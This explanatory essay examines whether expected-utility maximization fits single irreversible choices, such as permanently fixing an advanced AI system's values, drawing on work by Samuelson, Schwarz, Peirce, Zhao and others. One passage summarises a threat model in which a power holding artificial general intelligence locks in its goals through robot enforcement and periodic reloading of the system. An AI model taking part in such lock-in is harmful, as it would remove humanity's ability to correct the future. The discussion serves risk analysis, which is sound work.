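# Expected-utility maximization for single irreversible choices that shape humanity's future

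## What is expected utility, and what is special about a choice made once?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in philosophy and economics, of how to choose rationally when the results of one's options are uncertain. An agent who follows it lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives every outcome two numbers, one for how much she prefers it and one for how likely it is. She multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Economists also use the theory to predict what people do, but in many situations its predictions are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that these poor predictions do not settle whether people *should* choose this way.

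A common defence of expected-utility maximization is that it does best on average. Someone who makes thousands of small bets by this rule will very probably end up with more than someone who follows a different one. But a few choices are made only once, and some of those could shape the whole future of humanity. Deciding which values a very capable AI system will permanently pursue would be one such choice, and there would be no repeated tries over which to average the results.

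### Value, utility and their expectations

Decision theorists often interpret the probabilities in expected utility theory as credences, an agent's degrees of confidence, though the arithmetic also works with objective chances, such as the even odds of a fair coin. For a choice without precedent, usually only credences are available. Nobody has a record of past attempts to fix an AI system's values for all time, so a 90% probability of success can only be someone's degree of confidence, or the degree of confidence the evidence supports.

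Value is the amount of good in an outcome, measured in lives or welfare, for example, before considering any attitude to risk. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a group of people can either fix a powerful AI system's values permanently now, with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0, or take a safe, modest outcome worth 85. Fixing the AI's values has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, which is higher than 85. The numbers are invented and the example leaves out a lot, most obviously the option of waiting, but it is enough to show the difference between two rules that people tend to confuse.

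Utility is the number an agent gives to an outcome so that ranking options by its expectation matches her preferences between gambles. The word has an older sense: Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick meant pleasure or happiness by it, which would make it a kind of value. Most decision theorists today mean only a measure of preference. The expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A, and u(o) is its utility.

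These numbers have to do more than rank the outcomes. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The theory therefore needs some way to measure the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

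Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured utilities by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, offer her a lottery between those two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like the zero and the unit of a temperature scale. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4, still three quarters of the way up, and no ranking of options would change. The procedure assumes that she rates lotteries by their expected utility, so it cannot show that she ought to. To show that, von Neumann and Morgenstern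 relied on axioms, conditions on rational preference from which the expected-utility rule follows.

The same method applies to the AI case. The outcome worth 0 gets a utility of 0, and the outcome worth 100 gets a utility of 1. Fixing the values then has an expected utility of 0.9 for every agent who accepts the probabilities, so an agent's choice depends on the utility she assigns to the safe 85. If her utility rises in a straight line with value, 85 has a utility of 0.85, which is less than 0.9, and she should fix the values. Her utility may instead be concave, rising by less for each further unit of value, as a square-root curve does.

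| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Expected utility if u = value ÷ 100 | Expected utility if u = √value ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the values now | 100 (probability 0.9) or 0 (probability 0.1) | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Take the safe outcome | 85 for certain | 85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

With the square-root curve, the ranking reverses. An agent with this curve finds the gamble exactly as good as a sure 81, so she prefers a sure 85. She is still maximizing expected utility, even though she has turned down the option with the higher expected value. The objection that it is reckless to accept a 10% chance of losing everything for a slightly higher average therefore applies to maximizing expected *value*. Extending it to expected utility requires a further argument.

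Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic explanation of such a curve, for money, in 1738. A ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected payoff of 10,000 ducats. Buying it for 9,000 makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. This explanation does not carry over directly to the AI case, because ducats are a means to good things, whereas value is the good itself. The last thousand lives saved are arguably worth as much as the first thousand. An agent who places 85 at 0.92 may instead be cautious about gambles.

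The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls it strange that economists treat aversion to risk as the same thing as getting less and less out of extra money. A person could love risk and still get less out of each extra penny, or value every penny equally and still avoid risk. Risk-weighted theories address this objection by accounting for caution separately in the calculation.

### Four features of the AI case

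Fixing an AI system's values differs from a bet on roulette in at least four ways. People often conflate these differences with phrases like "we only get one shot", so it helps to consider each separately.

A one-shot choice is one that the agent will not face again and whose result will not average out with the results of similar choices. It need not be serious or irreversible. A town that picks a colour for its only bridge, unsure whether residents will like it, makes a one-shot choice even though it can repaint the bridge next year.

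The worst outcome of a single choice that shapes humanity's future is catastrophic, but that can also be true of a choice that recurs. A central bank sets interest rates several times a year, and a bad enough error could help bring on a depression. Economies recover from depressions, though, and no single meeting of the bank matters more than all the others combined.

The stakes of such a choice exceed those of all the agent's other choices combined. A shopkeeper who sells flags, for example, might order stock every week. Her order before a coronation may affect her profit more than all her other orders combined. She has placed hundreds of orders like it, can return unsold flags, and risks at most a disappointing month. Still, her lifetime average profit depends mostly on that one order, so repetition helps her much less than the number of orders would suggest.

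The choice is also irreversible, but irreversibility alone does not justify special precautions. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth. Irreversible choices can also be routine, as for a dentist who decides every week whether to pull a wisdom tooth. Sunstein also notes that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A couple who spend July in Greece, for example, can never spend that July anywhere else. A more useful measure is how much it would cost to restore the earlier situation, which is a matter of degree.

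These features are worth distinguishing because they call for different responses. An earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006), proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible and for catastrophic harm. Irreversibility is a reason to keep options open while there is more to learn, even if the possible loss is moderate. The chance of a catastrophe raises the problem of how much risk an agent should accept, which remains after she has learned all she can. Neither consideration depends much on whether the choice recurs. The AI case has all four features if we take the outcome worth 0 to be the loss of nearly everything people hope for from the future.

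### Absorbing states and lock-in

Probability theory has a strict notion of irreversibility, the absorbing state. In a process that moves by chance from one state to another, an absorbing state is one that the process has zero probability of leaving. A gambler with no money and no credit is in such a state because they can't place another bet.

An absorbing state need not be bad. Permanently fixing an AI system's values creates an absorbing state whether those values are excellent or terrible. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that is catastrophically bad. In the running case, fixing the values always leads to an absorbing state and has a 10% probability of leading to ruin.

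Whether a state is absorbing, like whether a choice is irreversible, depends largely on how it is described. Extinction is absorbing for humanity but may not be for civilisation. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives a probability of more than 50% that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. That figure is a judgement, without data that could settle the question.

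Lock-in means fixing some feature of the future, such as the values an AI system pursues, so that nobody can change it. Forethought objects that this strict definition, under which people "cannot leave" the locked-in state, excludes a ruling group that could change its mind but never will, although such groups are among the main cases people have in mind. Defining lock-in as any state that very probably persists would miss other cases, because a society might be stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust without any one condition lasting.

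The essay's preferred definition comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. "Notable" and "much less" are vague, so the definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence. An absorbing state is the extreme case, in which the chance of later change is zero. Real arrangements could at most come close to that, and how close they come matters for any argument that treats a choice as final.

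Societies have so far been in constant flux, and hardly anyone's plans for the distant future have survived, which gives reason to doubt that anything of the sort is possible. Forethought replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in a single slot. The flux also had causes that may not last: rulers died, could not determine what the next generation would value, and left no institution that reliably represented their goals.

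Suppose, though, that one dominant power had artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can. It could train a system to enforce a constitution and have every police and military robot obey that constitution. It could keep copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Such a regime might last indefinitely. This would require a good deal of technical progress in giving an AI system a chosen goal and verifying that the goal had stayed the same. The essay does not confidently predict such events and claims only that they are likely enough to deserve work now.

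### The question about the average

If the group in the AI case fixes the values, the future will be worth either 100 or 0, never the expected 90. A casino player can count on averaging roughly the expected value per round over a long evening, but the group chooses only once. This raises the question of why an average that will never be realised should guide the choice. A concave utility function does not remove the doubt, because the 0.90 it assigns to the gamble is also an average, taken over utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same doubt arises about choosing a career or a spouse, which people do a few times at most.

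## Does success in the long run justify anything about a single choice?

A casino player can rely on long-run averages because of the law of large numbers. If she plays the same game repeatedly, the rounds are independent, and each has an expected utility of μ, then the weak form of the law says that the probability of her average gain per round lying within any given margin of μ, however small, tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows. The strong form says that, with probability 1, her average converges to μ. People use this law to argue that maximizing expected utility is a good policy, because someone who always picks the game with the highest μ will almost surely end up with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the probabilist William Feller with a version of this argument.

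The argument has gaps even for choices that recur. The rounds may not be independent. For example, a patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next, because the first course helps resistant bacteria spread. Utilities may also not add across rounds, since by Bernoulli's reasoning a tenth big prize is worth less than the first. And even if long-run success has a probability of 1, it is not certain, because an endless run of losses remains possible.

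The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds another difficulty in a blog post, *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*. A result about the limit does not favour always maximizing expected utility over *minimizing* it in the first 10^100 decisions and maximizing it from then on, because both policies reach the same average in the limit. This difficulty is easy to answer, because averages usually get close to their expected values in much shorter runs. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the share of heads falls between 40% and 60% with a probability of about 96%. It is harder to explain why long-run averages should matter to people who almost never face the same decision twice.

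### Decisions that differ

Schwarz responds by dropping the assumption that the same problem repeats. An agent faces a series of n decision problems, which may all be different, and follows a strategy that picks one option in each. Let Uᵢ be the utility she actually gets from problem i, and let T = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ. The expected value of T is the sum of the expected utilities of the options she picked. If the problems are independent, the variance of T is also the sum of the variances of the Uᵢ. Under some further assumptions, the central limit theorem applies, and T roughly follows a bell curve around its expected value.

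A small average advantage can become a near-certain lead over many decisions, even if it is barely noticeable in any one of them. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer gains on average 1 unit more per decision than a rival with a different strategy, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 units. After n decisions, her expected lead is n units, but its standard deviation is only 10√n. If the differences follow a bell curve, she has a 54% chance of being ahead after one decision, 84% after 100, and 99.9% after 900.

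The proof depends on three conditions, and a lock-in choice puts all of them in trouble.

The long-run argument requires that the agent's earlier choices not affect which problems she faces later. A group that permanently fixes an AI system's values also determines which decisions people will face afterwards. If the values are bad enough, people may have no decisions left to make.

The outcome of one problem must be independent of the outcome of another. After a lock-in, the success of every later decision depends partly on which values the system ended up with. Schwarz thinks this condition and the previous one could probably be weakened, and some versions of the central limit theorem allow some dependence.

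The remaining condition, named after the mathematician Lindeberg, rules out a problem that dwarfs the rest. Let sₙ be the standard deviation of the total. For any fixed fraction ε, deviations larger than ε × sₙ in single problems must account for a share of the total variance that shrinks to zero as n grows. In the running AI case, with utility equal to value, fixing the values yields 100 or 0 and has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 100² = 900. A thousand other decisions with a standard deviation of 0.1 each have a combined variance of only 10. Fixing the values then accounts for about 99% of the variance, and the total falls into one of two clumps about 100 units apart instead of following a bell curve. The group would need nearly nine million of the small decisions to bring that share down to 1%.

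Schwarz finds it fairly realistic to assume that no decision dwarfs the others. That seems right for everyday life, but not for a choice like this one. For such cases he suggests arguing separately that one principle should cover all decisions, but the theorem doesn't support that claim. A rule could maximize expected utility in ordinary decisions but, when one choice outweighs all the others combined, pick the option whose worst outcome is best. It would agree with expected utility wherever the theorem applies, so its long-run record there would be equally good. In the AI case it would pick the safe 85. The rule may well be ad hoc, but that is an objection to its coherence, and the long-run argument was supposed to work without appealing to coherence.

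### Treble or nothing

Schwarz uses a version of gambler's ruin to illustrate how the simple long-run claim fails. A player starts with £1 and can bet everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads trebles her money and tails leaves her with nothing. If her utility equals her wealth in pounds, betting multiplies her expected utility by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so she bets every time.

| Rounds | Expected wealth (1.5ⁿ) | Chance of having anything left (0.5ⁿ) | Wealth if she has won every round (3ⁿ) |
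|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.50 | 1 in 2 | £3 |
| 10 | £57.67 | 1 in 1,024 | £59,049 |
| 20 | £3,325 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about £3.5 billion |

The player's expected wealth keeps growing, but she is practically certain to end up with nothing. Schwarz's theorem does not apply, because each stake depends on how the earlier bets went and her money multiplies from round to round instead of adding up.

The case refutes the claim that someone who always maximizes expected utility will probably get a lot of utility in the long run, but it is less clear whether it also refutes the rule itself. Hardly anyone values each extra pound equally up to billions of pounds. If her utility were the square root of her wealth, as in the AI example, betting would multiply her expected utility by 0.5 × √3, about 0.87, so she would keep her pound. If her utility equals her wealth, then by definition she prefers a 1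 in 1,024 chance of £59,049 to a sure £1, even after taking into account that she will almost certainly lose.

### Totals and averages

In the comments under the post, a reader who appears to be the philosopher Alexander Pruss objected that Schwarz had claimed too much. If each toss of a fair coin adds or subtracts 1, the expected total is always zero, but the actual total after an odd number of tosses is at least 1 away from zero. The total's typical distance from zero also grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the average is usually within a hundredth or two of zero, while the total is typically about 100 away from it. The theorem guarantees convergence for the average, but the commenter pointed out that an agent has reason to care about the total.

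A series of bets can lose money in the long run even if each bet has a positive expected value. In one game, the player in round i wins 2 × 2ⁱ/i pounds with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise loses 1/i pounds. Every round has a positive expected value. But the expected number of wins over an endless game is just one, so the player almost surely wins only finitely often, while her losses of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grow without limit. Her total loss is therefore infinite, even though her average loss per round shrinks to zero.

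Schwarz replied that because people live finite lives, what matters is that the total will probably be close to its expected value, and that the pathological games break the assumptions of the central limit theorem. This reply seems good enough for ordinary decisions. An agent can beat a rival strategy if her lead grows faster than its spread, as in the example above, even if her total does not converge.

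The commenter then posed a dilemma. If a policy is irrational in an endless scenario whenever it almost surely ends up behind some other policy, then people should sometimes not maximize expected utility, because ignoring small probabilities does better in the pathological games. If ending up behind doesn't make a policy irrational, it is unclear why ending up ahead in the normal cases should count in favour of expected utility. Schwarz conceded that perhaps one shouldn't always maximize expected utility, and defended only the weaker claim that a good rule should agree with it where the conditions of his argument hold. A lock-in choice does not meet those conditions, so the weaker claim doesn't settle whether to maximize expected utility when making one.

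### Samuelson's colleague

Some people think an unattractive bet becomes attractive if it is repeated enough times. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a bet on a single coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets because the law of averages would make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

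He was right about the odds. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he needs only 34 correct calls to avoid a loss. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of losing money at about 1 in 2,300. But the worst possible loss also grows from $100 to $10,000, and Samuelson argued that an expected-utility maximizer has to weigh every outcome, however improbable. He proved that a maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could produce must also refuse the series.

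The proof is easiest to follow from the last bet backwards. Suppose the colleague has taken 99 bets. However much he has won or lost, he would rather not take the hundredth, so he prefers a package of 99 bets to a package of 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to no bets at all. Samuelson's own sketch started from the first bet. Stefánsson, following the philosopher Lara Buchak, objects that someone who knows that 99 more bets are coming might accept the first one because of them. Starting from the last bet avoids this problem.

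The argument depends heavily on the condition about wealth levels. One utility curve that meets it is u(w) = −0.6^(w/100), where w is wealth in dollars. Winning $200 multiplies u by 0.36 and losing $100 multiplies it by about 1.667, for an average factor of roughly 1.013. Because u is negative, a factor above 1 makes things worse, whatever the starting wealth. A hundred independent bets multiply u by about 3.8 on average, so the package is much worse than the single bet. But the curve is implausibly steep, since a loss of $10,000 makes u more than 10²² times as bad.

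Suppose someone's utility falls by 2.5 for each dollar below her present wealth and rises by 1 for each dollar above it. She refuses the single bet because it would change her expected utility by 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25. She accepts two bets, which give her a quarter chance of +$400, a half chance of +$100 and a quarter chance of −$200, because they would change it by 100 + 50 − 125 = +25. Both choices maximize her expected utility. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply to her because she would accept the single bet if she were a few hundred dollars richer. Samuelson himself warned in a footnote that a long series might be optimal for someone whose attitude to the single bet changes with wealth.

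### What later work changed

Economists have since tried to work out which of these agents is typical. Ross (1999) argued in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common. Lippman and Mamer also found that a risk-averse investor may accept many independent investments together while refusing each one alone.

Whelan (2024) disagreed in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*. Ross's result requires, roughly, that utility has a lower limit for losses and no upper limit for gains. Economists usually assume smooth curves on which people accept a given gamble more readily as they get richer, and many of these curves do not meet Ross's conditions. For small bets and curves of this kind, Whelan proved that the wealth a person needs before accepting a package of bets rises with the number of bets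 in it. His calculations for some larger bets showed the same pattern. On one standard curve, a person needs $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it eleven times. Eleven losses would cost her $1,100, so at that threshold the worst case would leave her with $3. The result comes mainly from the fear of being wiped out, and sufficiently rich people on the same curves prefer more bets to fewer.

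Stefánsson objects to using Samuelson's theorem to show that refusing the single bet is irrational. Some readers use it this way because they think only a fool would refuse the hundred. Stefánsson points out that the proof depends on a principle called event-wise dominance: if you can divide the possibilities into events such that you prefer A to B given each event, you should prefer A to B. In the proof, the events are the possible results of the first 99 tosses. But each of those events contains a possibility in which the last toss wins and the colleague would be glad to have taken the last bet. Samuelson's result does not follow from a weaker principle that compares options only in fully specified states of the world. Event-wise dominance comes close to assuming expected utility theory, so someone who thinks rationality permits more caution than that theory allows already has reason to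 reject the principle.

It is still useful to distinguish adding risks from dividing them. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Each would have been small enough that the curve in his utility hardly mattered, and all hundred together would have put only $100 at risk. Likewise, an insurer's owners gain safety by splitting the risks among more people, not merely by covering more ships. A group about to fix an AI system's values has no obvious way to divide that choice into smaller ones, and making more choices of the same size would add to what it could lose.

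### Peirce's two packs

Probability seems to matter to a single choice even if the long run doesn't support that choice. The American philosopher Charles Peirce discussed this problem in 1878, using the example of a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. The first pack holds twenty-five red cards and one black, and the second holds twenty-five black and one red. A red card brings him eternal bliss and a black card everlasting woe. He should clearly choose the mostly red pack, even though he will never draw again.

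Peirce had trouble explaining why. On his view, a probability is the proportion of cases in which a certain kind of inference is true over a long series. A single draw has no such proportion, because the man gets either red or black. If he chooses the red pack and draws the black card, hearing that he acted reasonably is no consolation. Peirce saw that ordinary life differs only in degree, since a person takes a finite number of risks before death and can't be certain that they will average out.

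Peirce's solution was to enlarge the person's interests. To reason logically, he argued, we have to care about a community without limits, one that extends beyond our own lives and even our geological epoch. The man with the two packs should therefore care equally about all cases of this sort. In that endless series, choosing the red pack succeeds 25 times out of 26. Peirce thought it was enough to hope that the community would last forever, without claiming to know it, because nothing could prove the hope false.

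Peirce's remedy doesn't settle the matter. The red pack is plainly the better choice for a man who cares only about himself, even if he is the last person alive, so its obviousness can't depend on a hope about the distant future. The remedy works even less well for lock-in or extinction, because the draw puts the community itself at stake. If a black card means that humanity ends, the later cases that were supposed to supply the frequency never happen.

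Someone who treats probabilities as credences can avoid part of the puzzle, because a credence of 25/26 in drawing red makes sense even if there is only one draw. They still have to explain why credences should guide action, but the example makes it hard to doubt that they should.

Peirce's example is easy, however, because there are only two possible results and the red pack gives a higher chance of the better one. Almost every theory of choice recommends it. The example doesn't show how to weigh a chance of something wonderful against a certainty of something merely good. If the man could also decline to draw and live forever in modest comfort, most people would find the choice difficult, and that is the choice that resembles the AI case. The puzzle gives good reason to take probabilities seriously in a single choice, but no reason yet to multiply them by utilities and add up the products.

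### Does the short run have its own standard?

The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that theorists were wrong to judge short-run choices by long-run standards. *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (Wedell and Bockenholt, 1990) describes her computer simulation of the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each further toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a seller using expected value would not sell the game at any finite price. Lopes simulated a hundred businesses that each sold it a million times at $100 a game. Ninety were still making money at the end, though all of them would go bankrupt if they continued long enough.

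Lopes thinks a sensible person facing one gamble may ask how likely they are to come out ahead. Samuelson's colleague has a one in two chance of losing with a single bet and almost no chance of losing with a hundred, so on her view he can consistently refuse the one and accept the hundred. In a later paper, which Stefánsson quotes, Lopes called his decision "eminently sensible" and counted its conflict with expected utility theory among the strongest arguments against the theory.

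Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel criticised her article in *Risk* (1983). They suggested instead that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and that a shift in that point can reverse their preferences. This could explain the colleague's answers without a special logic for the short run. According to Stefánsson, they also held that Samuelson's theorem needs only assumptions that are weaker than expected utility theory and normatively unobjectionable. Stefánsson disputes this last point and has the stronger case, since one of the assumptions is event-wise dominance.

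Experiments confirm that people treat single and repeated gambles differently, but they don't establish which choices are better. Wulff, Hills and Hertwig (2012), in *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays*, had participants choose between fairly safe gambles and long shots with a higher expected value. One group received the sum of a hundred draws from their chosen gamble, and another received a single draw multiplied by a hundred. Each gamble had the same expected payoff in both groups, but the first group chose the long shots more often. However, *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, which reports seven studies with 2,391 participants, found that repetition reduced two well-known departures from expected utility without eliminating them.

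The chance of coming out ahead is a poor guide on its own. Samuelson showed that always picking the option more likely to leave you better off can produce circular preferences. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $10, Y is doing nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $10. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time.

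An agent can avoid the circle by fixing a target and choosing the option most likely to reach it. She is then still maximizing expected utility, with a utility of 1 for every outcome that reaches the target and 0 for every other. In the AI case, her choice depends on where she sets the target, since 80 favours the safe 85 and 90 favours fixing the values. She would also ignore how far an outcome falls short. With a target of 90, she would still fix the values even if the 10% risk were of a future full of suffering instead of one worth 0, because the chance of reaching the target would still be 90%. Lopes's fuller account uses the target only to screen out options that are too unlikely to reach it, then ranks the rest by something else, such as expected value. That is more plausible as a description of how people choose, but someone deciding for all of humanity would still need to justify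 both the target and the ranking.

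## Can other choices, other people or background chance supply the averaging?

Philosophers have tried to supply the average that a single choice lacks from three sources: the thousands of other choices a person makes in her life, the choices other people make, and the large amount of good and bad in the world that she cannot affect.

### A lifetime of different choices

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, imagines an official who must respond to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The other is sure to save 400. Many people would choose the sure 400, and at first this seems permissible. But if disease agencies around the world faced a hundred such decisions with independent results, always choosing the risky response would have only about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people in total than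 always choosing the safe one.

Zhao's argument has two premises. The first is about a long series of decisions, not necessarily alike, each between a riskier option with a higher expected value and a safer option with a lower one. He claims that anyone who is not extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer to take the higher expected value every time, provided that the series is long enough, the gambles are independent and the series is "well-behaved". The second premise is that a person should make each choice according to the series of choices she prefers overall, even if she would rather play safe this time.

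To support the claim about series, Zhao uses Ross's theorem on accepting many good bets together. He pairs each riskier option with its safer rival and imagines a bet whose payoff is the riskier option's payoff minus the safer one's. Every such bet has a positive expected value, so someone who would accept a long run of them prefers the riskier series. "Extraordinarily risk-averse" means that a person's utility falls exponentially or faster as losses grow. For example, someone with the utility function u(x) = −4^(−x), where x is in dollars, would rather lose $5 for certain than run a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10. Hardly anyone is that cautious, but ruling out extraordinary risk aversion also rules out the logarithm of wealth, a common utility function on which losing everything is infinitely bad.

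Zhao gets from the series to the single choice by relying on resolute choice, the principle of picking the best overall plan at the outset and sticking to it. Under its main rival, sophisticated choice, a person predicts her later decisions and reasons backwards from them. When only one decision remains, a moderately cautious person chooses the safe option. Knowing this, she also chooses it in the decision before, and so on back to the first. She ends up with the series of safe choices even though she prefers the risky series and could easily have carried it out. Zhao extends the reasoning from one life to everybody's choices, arguing that someone who chooses the safe option while wanting everyone else to maximize expected value makes an exception for herself that she cannot justify.

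Zhao uses "well-behaved" to exclude a series in which one decision swamps the others, such as an ordinary person's everyday decisions plus a gamble with a million lives. Lindeberg's condition excludes such series from Schwarz's theorem too. Zhao later concedes that his argument does not oblige a person to maximize expected value in these cases. He considers them rare, but a lock-in that fixed an AI system's values for all time would be one.

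In the running AI case, the agent with the square-root utility curve prefers the safe 85 to fixing the values. Suppose her other choices will add 10 units of value whatever happens. She then rates fixing the values at 0.9756 and the safe outcome at 0.9747, so she barely prefers fixing them. But a bad lock-in would probably destroy the gains from her other choices too. In that case, her rating for fixing the values drops to 0.944, and she goes back to the safe option.

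Resolute choice even supports her caution, because she would rather plan to maximize expected value everywhere except in this one decision than plan to maximize it everywhere. Counting everyone's choices changes little, because a lock-in would also shape the choices people make later.

### Caution in small gambles

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses similar reasoning against risk-weighted theories, which give a gamble's better outcomes less weight than their probabilities would. Her example is Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but would have taken a hundred. Suppose he values every dollar equally but squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A single bet is then worth −$25 to him (−100 + 0.5² × 300), while a package of a hundred is worth more than $4,000. He would accept any package of three or more.

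This seems to make sense of his answers, but people face small gambles all their lives, such as choosing between a reliable bicycle and an unreliable train. Thoma argues that the colleague may consider one bet on its own only if he has good reason to think he would reach the same verdict if he considered all his future choices. He would not, because if he is resolute and looks at his whole life, he accepts nearly every such bet and behaves almost like an expected-utility maximizer. If he may consider bets one at a time, his choices depend on how he happens to divide up his life, and the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

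Her argument is strong for small gambles that recur. She adds that even a sophisticated agent can accept them if he never knows which will be the last, because he then has no known final decision to reason back from. A lock-in is different because people might well know in advance that it would be the last decision of its kind.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* replies to both Thoma and Zhao. He proves that if someone faces the same decision enough times, expected utility theory agrees with expected value for many utility curves, including all those on which her caution about a fixed gamble steadily rises, or steadily falls, with the amount she already has. But the number of repetitions needed depends on the curve and the gamble. He also finds that cautious theories can still disagree with expected value when the stakes are very high (as they are in a lock-in), when the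 decision comes near the end of a life, when the options have equal expected values, or when the agent has certain attitudes to risk.

### Other people's gambles

Someone who devotes her career to a project with a 1% chance of success will probably achieve nothing. She may take comfort in the thought that a thousand people who share her values are working on other projects with the same odds. If the projects are independent, they can expect about ten successes, and the chance of none is about 1 in 23,000. This gives her a reason to think of her career as part of a shared effort, but it gives no such reason to someone without these companions, even if her project has the same prospects.

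The reassurance also depends on people's gambles failing for different reasons. Zhao notes that if one coin toss settled all hundred of the colleague's bets, the colleague would face an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept that. He does not apply his argument to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because a theory that is false on one occasion is false on all of them.

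Shared errors limit how much a group can gain from averaging. Suppose a hundred isolated groups each fixed the values of an AI system that governed only their own region, with the same odds and payoffs as in the AI case. The standard deviation is 30 for one group and, if the results are independent, 3 for the average across the hundred. With a correlation of 0.25 between any two groups, the standard deviation of the average is about 15, and adding more groups could not bring it below 15. A substantial correlation seems likely if the groups train their systems in the same way, rely on the same tests, or share a mistaken idea of what is good.

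### Many small risks of ending everything

Having more people take risks makes matters worse if any one of them can put everyone in an absorbing state. Rozendal (2020), in *The problem of collective ruin*, compares this to gambler's ruin and a tragedy of the commons. Each decision-maker accepts a small chance of existential catastrophe for a local benefit. If a hundred of them each take an independent 1% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

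Correlation now has the opposite effect and lowers the total risk. If the hundred risks all depended on the same unknown fact, so that either every action was disastrous or none was, the total risk would still be only 1%. Independent errors help when good results can offset bad ones, but no number of successes can offset extinction.

Expected-value reasoning leads to this trap if each actor counts only part of the loss. Suppose the future is worth 100 and each of a hundred actors cares only about an equal share, worth 1. A risky action gives an actor an extra 0.5 if there is no catastrophe, but adds a 1% risk of losing everything. Each actor does better by taking the risk, whatever the others do. If they all take it, each has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.55, compared with 1 if they all refrain.

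An actor who counted the whole future would weigh a gain of 0.5 against an expected loss of about 1, and refuse. So the trap does not refute maximizing expected value for everyone, but it does show that a risk is not acceptable just because it is small and many others are taking similar ones. Rozendal recommends against any action that could raise the risk of existential catastrophe unless it has obvious wider benefits that outweigh the risk.

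### Background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) asks whether factors unrelated to the choice can supply the averaging. His argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of outcome and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the first gives any chance of $2. Under almost every theory of rational choice, including the risk-weighted ones, people should reject a dominated option.

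In the AI case neither option dominates, because the safe option is more likely to yield at least 85 and fixing the values is more likely to yield at least 100. But an agent who cares about the total value in the world also has to consider everything her choice does not affect, such as the lives people have already lived and whatever exists in distant galaxies. She is very unsure how much that is worth. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and assumes that the background is independent of her choice and its result and that its value adds to theirs.

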